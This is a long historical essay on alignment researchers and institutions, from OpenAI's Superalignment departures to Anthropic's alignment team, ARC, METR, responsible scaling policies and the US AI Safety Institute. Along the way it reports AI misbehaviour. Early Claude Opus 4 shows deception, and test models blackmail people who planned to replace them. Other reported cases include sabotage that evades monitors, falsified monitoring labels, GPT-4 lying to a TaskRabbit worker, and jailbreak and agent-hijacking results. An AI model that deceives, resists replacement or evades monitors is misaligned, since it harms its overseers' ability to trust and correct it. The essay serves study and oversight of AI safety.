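Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Goldman (2024) for *Exodus at OpenAI* that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at the company were still there by late August 2024. His count is partly second-hand, since he had left in April, and it covers more than the Superalignment team. Goldman also named eight people who had left after Sutskever and Leike: Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato, Jeffrey Wu and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman.

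At least three of the eight went to Anthropic. Kirchner co-wrote the company's account of its 2026 experiment with automated researchers. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, describes Burns as a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Schulman took over OpenAI's alignment research when Leike left, then moved to Anthropic himself less than three months later.

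| Researcher | Role at OpenAI | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-led Superalignment | Anthropic, May 2024 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-led Superalignment | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence, June 2024 |
| Collin Burns | First author of the weak-to-strong experiment | Anthropic; chosen in 2026 to direct CAISI, then replaced by Chris Fall before he had started |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Worked on the weak-to-strong experiment | Anthropic |
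| John Schulman | Led alignment research after Leike | Anthropic, August 2024; Thinking Machines, Murati's start-up, February 2025 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Contributed to the Superalignment announcement | Dismissed by OpenAI in April 2024; started an investment fund |
| Bowen Baker and Leo Gao | Worked on the weak-to-strong experiment | Still publishing safety research at OpenAI in March 2025 |

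Leike probably influenced Burns and Kirchner's choice of Anthropic more than their decision to leave OpenAI. They had worked closely with him, he advertised for staff when he announced his move, and at Anthropic they could continue the same research under him. But Kokotajlo told Goldman that the departures from OpenAI were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up".

### What OpenAI kept

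OpenAI kept the models, the training methods, the remaining staff and some of the research. In June 2024 it published another paper on model-written critiques, which listed Leike as an author although he had already left. It no longer had a separate team with its own leaders and a claim, however weak in practice, to a share of the computing power. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work across its research, according to Silicon Republic's *Former OpenAI safety lead joins rival firm Anthropic* (2024). Kokotajlo confirmed that some former members had joined other teams where they could work on similar projects.

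OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee on the day Leike announced his move, as Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic* (2024) noted. Altman was one of its first members, and Paul Christiano now sits on it. The committee's job was to make recommendations about safety decisions, while Superalignment, the team Altman had dismantled, had done research. The committee was therefore not a replacement for Superalignment, although Morris (2024) presented it as one in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*.

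OpenAI has since said little about its plans for aligning AGI. It publishes model evaluations and a safety framework, but in May 2026 it declined to comment on its current approach to alignment, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. When the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, Tech Brew reports, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." That was an exaggeration at best, since OpenAI still employed alignment researchers and dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that October. OpenAI has also hired from Anthropic, including its head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, in February 2026.

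Leike himself provided the best evidence that OpenAI could manage without him. In his January 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved*, he judged OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to be as well aligned as Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time, on the measure he trusts most. OpenAI reached that level some twenty months after he left. The comparison only covers models that people can still supervise, which was the part of the problem Altman and Brockman had said they would concentrate on. It doesn't show whether OpenAI is ready for models that people can't supervise.

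### Leike's work at Anthropic

In a post quoted by Fortune (2024), Leike wrote, "I'm excited to join @AnthropicAI to continue the superalignment mission!" He said his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. According to Data Phoenix, he would report to Jared Kaplan, the Anthropic co-founder who had led the scaling-laws research, and Anthropic's existing scalable oversight researchers would report to Leike.

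Anthropic had already published experiments on scalable oversight in November 2022, before Leike joined. Its *Alignment Science Blog* lists the company's alignment research back to 2022, but all the work it lists on weak-to-strong training and automated researchers dates from after he arrived. It looks as though Leike brought the plan for that work with him. Some of it would surely have happened anyway, because models became good enough to run experiments only during those years.

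One strand of the work is automated auditing, in which an AI agent tries to provoke another model into misbehaving. The agent might test Claude as a shopping assistant on the dark web, or threaten it with an imminent shutdown that Claude can prevent only by harming people. The method draws on earlier work at both companies. Anthropic used language models to write more than 150 tests of other models in 2022, and OpenAI called for an automated search for bad behaviour in its 2023 announcement.

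At first the audits found many problems, including record rates of deception in early versions of Claude Opus 4. In 2025 Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about the dangers of scaling up reinforcement learning, though he now says the memo aged badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, did much better than the May models, and Opus 4.5 did better again in November. To stop models from doing things like blackmailing people who planned to replace them, his colleagues made three fairly simple additions to training: examples of good behaviour, practice situations for reinforcement learning, and artificial data for the reward model. That kind of misbehaviour then fell to essentially zero on the tests.

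A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. Leike's colleagues looked inside the models to estimate how much this affected the results. They also traced much of Opus 4.5's awareness of tests to one set of training data and removed that data. If awareness had been hiding bad behaviour, removing the data should have exposed more of it, but the finished model was both less aware and better behaved. Leike concluded that awareness played only a minor part in the results, though he could not speak for other companies' models. The evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because other parts of the training may have changed at the same time.

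In March 2026 Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models for testing auditing methods. Researchers planted hidden behaviours in the models, so they can measure how often a method finds those behaviours. This carries out the third part of OpenAI's Superalignment plan at Anthropic.

The improvement of 2025, a score of nearly zero on one family of tests, evidently did not rule out problems elsewhere. In July 2026 Anthropic published four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. In October it published examples of unintended actions by Claude, both in tests and in the company's own use, which it lists on its team page, *Alignment*.

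The team's second line of work is automating the research itself, which had already produced the agents that beat human researchers at weak-to-strong training. By January 2026, Claude was doing most of the team's transcript reading and could mostly run standard experiments by itself. Almost a year earlier, Sonnet 3.7 had become the first Claude model to pass the team's interview in which job candidates brainstorm research ideas. In March, Anthropic published A3, an agent that repairs safety failures in language models with very little human help.

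Leike gives one rough measure of how useful the AI tools were. In an informal poll around the release of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If 90 people with the tools are as good as 100 without them, the tools make each person about 11% more productive, and at 75 people the figure is 33%. This is a useful gain, but in 2023 Leike hoped for a factor of about 100. The poll is a year old, and the models have improved a lot since.

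Leike's current role is uncertain. An undated MATS biography lists him as a co-lead of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. However, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, September 2026) describes Evan Hubinger as the leader of alignment science there. The two may share the job, or the biography may be out of date.

### How far has alignment come?

Leike wrote in January that he was more optimistic about alignment than ever. He still wanted to leave the problem of aligning superintelligence to an automated researcher as good as human ones. He thinks people will be able to check such a model's work because it will be in their own field and at their own level. He also argues that if people could eventually have solved the problem, the model can too. He warned that the automation of AI research had already begun and might leave little time, and that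 the work still has to be done even if people know how to do it.

The plan's weak point is checking the research. Many copies of a model would produce more than people can read, so other models will have to do much of the checking. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers found that models could spoil machine-learning experiments and research decisions without being noticed by the models monitoring them, and that Claude 3.7 was better at this than Claude 3.5. The monitors had only simple instructions, and a human expert might have done better. A study from April 2026 raised another concern, finding that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

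Hubinger agrees with Leike about current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he called most current language models pretty well aligned and said he would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical person. He was still very worried about future models. Leike and other colleagues commented on the essay before he published it.

Hubinger sounded gloomier by September 2026. That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry, writing that neither company was acting responsibly. Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

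Leike's plan, which he took from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, is to hand the alignment problem to a trusted model. Hubinger presumably doesn't count that as a plan for solving the problem, at least until someone can show that the model deserves the trust. Leike would not call the problem solved either. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* groups him with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher outside the big laboratories who thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. Greenblatt has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, given the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

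## Paul Christiano leaves OpenAI and founds the Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021, a month after the company announced Amodei's departure, but he did not join Anthropic. On 27 April he announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC), according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. ARC was a nonprofit for theoretical research, and at first he was its only staff member. Within two years it also had a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. That team's work led to AI companies' safety frameworks, which are published rules on what precautions each danger requires.

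### Why he left

In *AMA*, an online question session held days after the announcement, Christiano said he mainly wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work, and that OpenAI wasn't the best place for it. He would probably have gone sooner if his colleague Geoffrey Irving hadn't departed and left him managing the alignment team.

He also wrote that it was "definitely not a complete coincidence" that he left around the same time as the others. Many of the people he used to talk to had gone, so he had less reason to stay. Their departure had already shaken up OpenAI's safety work, and it felt like a good moment to hand over his team, though he acknowledged this might be a rationalisation.

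Christiano left alone, whereas Amodei and his colleagues had demanded more authority, negotiated their exit together and started a competitor. He still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do applied alignment research. He had spent much of his time there starting that kind of work, and Leike now led the team he had left. What Christiano did next fits his explanation, though he may have been polite about a former employer. By July 2022 ARC had received a little over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. That is enough to pay a few theorists but not to train large models.

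Christiano estimated that he had about a 50% chance of finding an algorithm that looks on paper as if it should align powerful AI systems. He wrote that most people around him thought he would fail but were glad he was trying.

### Questions that people cannot judge

The robot hand had shown in 2017 that training on human approval can reward work that only looks right. Christiano continued to work on this problem after he left OpenAI.

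His main answer until then had been iterated amplification. A person who can't answer a hard question splits it into easier ones, gives those to copies of an AI assistant and combines the replies. Researchers train a new assistant to produce the combined answer directly, then repeat the process with copies of the new assistant. Suppose the first assistant can do what a person does in ten minutes, and the person can consult ten copies of it. If nothing is lost in training, the second assistant can do the equivalent of 11 ten-minute stints of work, and the third can do 111.

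The method works only if people can break the hard question into steps they understand. A network trained on enormous amounts of data may pick up knowledge that people couldn't reach through such steps. ARC's first project was about how to extract that knowledge.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor network forecasts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and a search program chooses the actions whose forecast looks best to a person.

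But the forecast also looks perfect if a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the network probably had to infer that the diamond is gone. This is latent knowledge, which is somewhere in the network's calculations but never appears in the video.

One remedy is to train another network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal calculations and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" People watch recordings and answer the same question, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. ARC hoped the reporter would learn to translate the predictor's calculations into an answer, but it could instead learn to predict what a person watching the recording would believe.

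| What happens | What the camera shows | Person's answer | Translating reporter | Person-imitating reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

The two reporters score the same in the first two rows, and in the third, training penalises the truthful one. If people label 10,000 recordings and the thief fools them in 20, the translating reporter makes 20 "mistakes" and the imitating one makes none. Removing those 20 recordings only makes their scores equal, and training will then produce whichever reporter is easier to learn. More labels of the same kind don't help, because every label records what a person believed.

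Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by playing a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who describes a situation in which it fails. The builder might give the labellers AI assistants so that fewer thefts fool them. The breaker replies that a clever enough theft would still fool both the labellers and their assistants. The builder might penalise reporters that need a lot of computation, since imitating a person's whole train of thought should take a lot of it. The breaker then supposes that the predictor represents the vault in terms of atoms, or something stranger, rather than diamonds and thieves. Translation could then take more computation than imitation. They called this problem ontology identification, and none of the strategies in their report solved it.

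Christiano wanted a method that would hold up even in the worst case, because nobody can tell beforehand how a future network will represent the world. The breaker needs only one imaginable case to win, so a strategy that loses the game might still work well on every network anyone actually builds. This demanding standard helps explain why he thought the work belonged outside a company with products to release.

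ARC's published report led the volunteers of EleutherAI to start their own research project on the problem, as they explain in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

### ARC's theory in 2025 and 2026

ARC later turned to the more general question of how to explain a network's behaviour from its weights, the numbers set during training. In the vault example, the normal explanation for a picture of a diamond is that there is a diamond. If that explanation doesn't account for a particular forecast, something unusual may have happened to the camera, even if nobody can say what.

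A related problem is estimating very rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random tests reveal it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails on one in a billion questions, a million tests have only about a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but a model that answers a billion questions a day would fail about once a day. ARC wants to estimate the failure rate from the model's weights, without waiting for a failure. The approach has critics, and LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* index includes a May 2025 essay by David Matolcsi on the obstacles to this part of the plan.

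This research has to start with very small networks. In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, as test cases for predicting a network's behaviour from its weights as accurately as by running it. GPT-3 had more than 100 million times as many parameters. It isn't clear whether Christiano still runs ARC. He is described as ARC's executive director in one undated version of MATS's page *Paul Christiano*, and as its former leader in another.

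### Testing GPT-4

Beth Barnes, who had worked on alignment at both DeepMind and OpenAI, ran ARC's evaluation project, ARC Evals. Christiano was one of its two advisers. An early METR page left open whether the project would ever set safety standards.

OpenAI gave the team access to early versions of GPT-4 before releasing the model in March 2023. The team tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to a new server, earn money to pay for it and avoid being shut down. In *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023), Barnes explained that her team started from the easiest way an AI system might take power and turned the hardest steps into tasks, such as using a credit card to set up a server that runs a copy of the model. The testers watched where GPT-4 failed, gave it a better tool if that might help, and tried again. They sometimes corrected its mistakes or chose the best of several suggestions, because they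 wanted to know how far it was from succeeding.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the team found the model ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. In one typical failure Barnes described, GPT-4 could identify all the steps of a phishing attack, which uses a fake website to steal people's passwords, but sent the email before building the website.

In the best-known result, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs service, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out robots. When the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, GPT-4 lied and said it had a vision impairment. Many people took this as a sign that the model could already talk its way past human defences.

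ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* includes details that make GPT-4's lie to a TaskRabbit worker less impressive. The testers had told GPT-4 to hire a person and given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card. It had no web browser, so a researcher carried out its clicks and typed back what the screen showed. When GPT-4 first got stuck at a CAPTCHA, it decided to delegate the puzzle to another copy of itself, and the researcher replaced that thought with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The attempt failed because GPT-4 left the worker a five-star review and a 10% tip before submitting the solution, and by then the CAPTCHA had expired. But GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, just after reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot.

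The evaluation provided only limited evidence that the model was safe. ARC's testers couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further) for their tasks, and they never had access to the version OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. ARC also had no power to stop the release.

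The tests had one unwelcome effect. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* acknowledges that Auto-GPT's developer said a description of ARC's work had inspired him. Auto-GPT is a program that lets a language model pursue a goal by itself.

In September 2023, ARC Evals announced it would leave ARC and become an independent nonprofit. About two months later it renamed itself METR, for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, according to PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*. Christiano advised it and sat on its board for a time, but METR's *Paul Christiano* states he no longer has any connection with it.

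### From tests to safety frameworks

A test is of little use unless someone has decided what to do if a model passes it. In June 2023 Barnes was already arguing that a lab should have to show that a model is safe before building a much larger one, not only before releasing it, because using it inside the company could be almost as risky. She wanted labs to enlarge their models in small steps, with a check at each step.

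Christiano never worked for Anthropic, but his work shaped its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published the policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its general proposal, but it thanked ARC Evals for originating the framework that "inspired our approach". METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits Christiano with "much of the intellectual content and design".

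Such a policy consists of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company must be able to stop users from getting that help and stop thieves from copying the model's weights. If it can't stop the users, it must not use the model, even internally. If it can't stop the thieves, it must secure the weights as well as possible and build no more models of this kind until its security improves. METR also wanted companies to specify in advance how they would test for danger, and to let outsiders check that they kept their commitments.

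Anthropic arranged its commitments in AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled loosely on the safety levels of biological laboratories. The 2023 version looked like this:

| Level | Models | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess | None of note |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but nothing more useful than a search engine; Claude was here in 2023 | Anthropic's existing safety and security measures |
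| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or a limited ability to act autonomously | Unusually strong security; no release if expert testers find a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse |
| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | To be written before any model reached ASL-3 |

Anthropic would have to pause training more powerful models if its models improved faster than its precautions. It hoped this would make safety research commercially valuable, because solving the safety problem would let training resume.

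OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework the following May. Anthropic (2026) claims some of the credit, and Mowshowitz, though very critical of the company, agrees in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Ministers also influenced companies by asking for such policies. METR's proposal cites a speech on responsible scaling by Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies besides Anthropic that had such a framework by early 2026. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice for the EU's AI Act have since made publishing one a legal matter for developers of the most advanced models.

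### Cover for racing, or a pause with conditions?

People who wanted AI development to stop were suspicious from the start, and thought the term "responsible scaling" took for granted that scaling could be responsible. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* suggests "Conditional Pause Commitments" as a more honest name. It also quotes Oliver Habryka, who complained that people were conflating ARC Evals' ideal policy with the only real one, Anthropic's. In 2021, Christiano himself had listed providing "social cover for irresponsible projects" among the ways his research might do harm.

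*RSPs are pauses done right*, the main defence of RSPs that autumn, replied that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy, whereas an if-then commitment specifies when to stop. METR added that people who disagree about the danger can support the same commitment, because development continues unless tests find dangerous abilities. After readers complained, METR clarified that voluntary commitments would not be enough and were no substitute for regulation.

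The defence depends on companies stopping, and METR foresaw that if only careful companies stopped, careless ones would take the lead. It therefore suggested an exception letting a company continue if its competitors' models were dangerous enough and it had tried everything else. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

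Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic widened the exception in its policy. The first version allowed looser rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed them whenever a competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent precautions. The third, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause.

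Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that better models were out before the results came in. Governments had done little. Anthropic also couldn't achieve the strictest security it might need, enough to keep out the most capable state hackers, without help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could mean a pause.

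By then, the policy had led Anthropic to develop filters that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. Anthropic built them to meet its own ASL-3 standard, which it first applied in May 2025, and has kept them. But Mowshowitz objected that the new version replaces hard commitments with arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. Their view of the 2026 decision is sensible, but it concedes much of what critics said in 2023. Defenders said then that these policies were pauses with conditions attached, but Anthropic, which wrote the first one, has since removed the pause.

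### The policies in late 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own commitments include keeping the ASL-3 protections and publishing regular risk reports. The more demanding measures are recommendations for the industry, such as making a convincing argument that not even a company's chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe.

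The most important threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts it as reached if progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, and automation is a plausible cause. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is a factor of 9. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, which squares the gain to 81 rather than doubling it to 18.

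On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a day earlier the company had assessed its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as not having reached the threshold, though with some uncertainty. He points out that both can be true, because the assessment was about a single model and the statement to investors was about where the research is heading. The difference also supports the complaint that thresholds are hard to interpret.

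Once the threshold is reached, Anthropic is expected to research much stronger security, keep complete logs of AI development inside the company, and have at least one independent expert review its risk reports, but it doesn't have to stop. Anthropic mostly grades its own progress. In October it announced that an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters had met a target almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. METR provides some outside scrutiny. It reports that it has reviewed several of the company's risk reports, and that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

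Then, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the decision, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks depend partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic has now shown some willingness. But the 2023 proposal covered building dangerous models as well as releasing them, and a pause on general release doesn't address the risk Barnes had warned about from use inside the company. Anthropic can also end the pause whenever it likes, since no published condition in its policy requires the pause.

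### Christiano as a trustee of Anthropic

When Anthropic adopted the first policy, Christiano was one of the original trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board had to consult the trust before changing the policy, so he had a formal say in any revision of a framework he had helped design. Any company could copy the framework, but Anthropic lost his advice as a trustee when he left the trust.

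Christiano stepped down as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to Anthropic's page on the trust. The institute was going to test models from Anthropic and its competitors, and helping to choose Anthropic's directors at the same time would have been a conflict of interest.

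## Paul Christiano joins the US government

Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, named Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute on 16 April 2024. The Biden administration had set up the institute five months earlier inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. NIST develops standards and guidelines but doesn't license AI models, so the job gave Christiano no power to stop a company from releasing one.

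Christiano's main duty was to design and run tests of frontier models for abilities that matter to national security, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He would also advise on how to carry out such tests and reduce the risks. The same day, Raimondo appointed an administrator, a social anthropologist, a political scientist and a specialist in international AI policy. Christiano had both trained and tested frontier models, and nothing in the official biographies of the other four suggests that any of them had done either.

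### Objections to the appointment

In early March, before the appointment was official, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that some of the agency's staff and scientists were threatening to resign over it. They objected to Christiano's ties to effective altruism, which they reportedly feared would damage the institute's objectivity. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others as much as possible, and many of them think that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the most important things anyone can do. Critics reply that this draws attention away from harms people can already measure, such as bias and misinformation. The staff were also angry about the process, because Raimondo was said to have chosen him directly, and one source alleged that the agency had rushed him through hiring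 in secret.

The evidence for a revolt is thin. VentureBeat cited at least two anonymous people with direct knowledge of the situation but did not say whether they worked at NIST. No one seems to have resigned publicly over the appointment. But the complaint about process came at a bad time for the agency. In December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee had criticised NIST for planning AI safety grants without announcing a competition. One possible recipient was the RAND Corporation, a think tank that also had links to effective altruism.

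Other critics objected to Christiano's forecasts. An Ars Technica article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, noted that he was known for predicting a 50% chance that AI development could end in "doom", and that some people feared his appointment would encourage unscientific thinking. That figure omits a condition Christiano gave in a 2023 podcast, where he guessed at even odds of doom shortly after AI systems reach human level. He also put the chance of an AI takeover that kills many or most people at 10% to 20%. Still, a measurement agency has no way to check such numbers, so its scientists might understandably have been uneasy.

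Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists partly defended Christiano. He called him "extremely qualified" to work on the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers that President Biden's executive order on AI had assigned to NIST. He also praised the quick hiring, since the order set tight deadlines. But he sympathised with the scientists, because NIST was used to careful, well-grounded measurement and now had to test for hypothetical risks. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider if NIST's best people left.

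The institute's published tests give little support to the fear about objectivity, because they consist mostly of tasks with right or wrong answers and none depends on Christiano's forecasts. His qualifications don't address the separate complaint about how he was hired.

### Access before release

On 29 August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give it access to major new models before and after release and work with it on ways to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to give the companies feedback together with the UK AI Safety Institute.

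Christiano had run a team at OpenAI and had been a trustee of Anthropic until that April. His connections may have made the talks easier, but they probably weren't decisive. Both companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to allow outside testing, and OpenAI had already let Christiano's nonprofit test GPT-4.

A test under the agreements goes roughly like this:

1. The company gives the government's testers access to a model it hasn't released yet.
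2. The testers connect the model to software tools, such as a command line, so that it can act as an agent, and set it tasks in areas such as biology, hacking and programming.
3. They give older models the same tasks for comparison, and try to get past the new model's safeguards.
4. They report to the company, which decides what to do. The public may get a summary later.

The agreements gave testing a firmer basis than the one-off invitation that led to the GPT-4 tests, but they were voluntary, and the companies kept the final decision.

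### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The first joint American and British test was of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model is now long out of date, but the test is a good example of the method. Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, and the two institutes published their results on 19 November. They compared it with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. These are some of the scores:

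| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into a mock computer system and find hidden data | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at the level of an apprentice | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improve a machine-learning model | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |

Three rows show the share of tasks the model completed. In the machine-learning row, 0% instead means the model made no improvement, and 100% means it matched the best improvement people had made.

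Small differences in the table mean very little. The American hacking test had 40 challenges, so 32.5% is 13 solved and 35% is 14. If a model has a 35% chance of solving each of 40 challenges, luck alone will typically move its score by about 7.5 percentage points:

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 40) ≈ 0.075

A month later the institutes published a test of OpenAI's o1, which solved 18 of the same 40 challenges. Its lead of four challenges is more convincing than it looks, because o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had.

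The test of safeguards, in which the American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, had a clearer result. Jailbreaks are ways of wording a request so that a model answers when it should refuse, and in most cases they got past Claude's built-in safeguards. The findings were published four weeks after the model went on sale.

The institute could tell a company how well a model hacked, but neither test included a score at which a model would be too dangerous to release. That decision depended on the company's own rules. Anthropic's were in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Christiano had helped design before he joined the government.

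### Hijacked agents

In January 2025, the institute published a study of agent hijacking, perhaps its best early technical work. An AI agent that reads someone's email is hijacked if it obeys instructions hidden in a message, for example to send the user's files to a stranger.

The testers ran an agent based on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces. The strongest attack already in the set succeeded 11% of the time, so a company that ran only the existing test would have thought its agent fairly safe. After the testers designed new attacks for this model, the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

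They also tried repeating attacks, since a real attacker can send more than one email. The average success rate was 57% with a single attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would have succeeded practically every time, so some attacks evidently worked on almost any attempt while others kept failing. A company deciding which weaknesses to fix needs to know about this difference, which an average over single attempts doesn't show.

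### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. According to Mitchell, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the same statement he said CAISI would keep commercial AI secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025) called the language somewhat contradictory and thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation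 took a more favourable view and saw the core mission as continuing under a new name.

Both had a point. According to a summary of the announcement by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy, CAISI would be industry's main government contact for testing and would keep making voluntary agreements with developers. The centre's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the rest of its remit. This includes unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. These tests overlap heavily with the ones Christiano joined to run. The centre also has to compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries, look for backdoors in the foreign ones, and resist foreign regulation it considers burdensome.

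The phrase "demonstrable risks" largely excludes the danger that worried Christiano most, that future AI systems might escape human control. Nobody can yet demonstrate that risk the way they can demonstrate that a model writes working malware. In practice, some tests are relevant to both kinds of risk, because a model that can break into computers is a national security problem whether or not a person is directing it.

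CAISI was still working with OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2025, when NIST (2025) announced that CAISI had found security problems in their advanced systems and that both companies had made improvements as a result. The British institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, also took part in the testing. OpenAI described one case in which CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining them with a hijacking attack, the testers could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is the clearest case of the tests making a product safer, and CAISI did not need power over the company to achieve it.

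### DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. It compared three of them with four American models on 19 tests and found the American ones better almost everywhere:

- The best American model completed over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.
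- With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- OpenAI's GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

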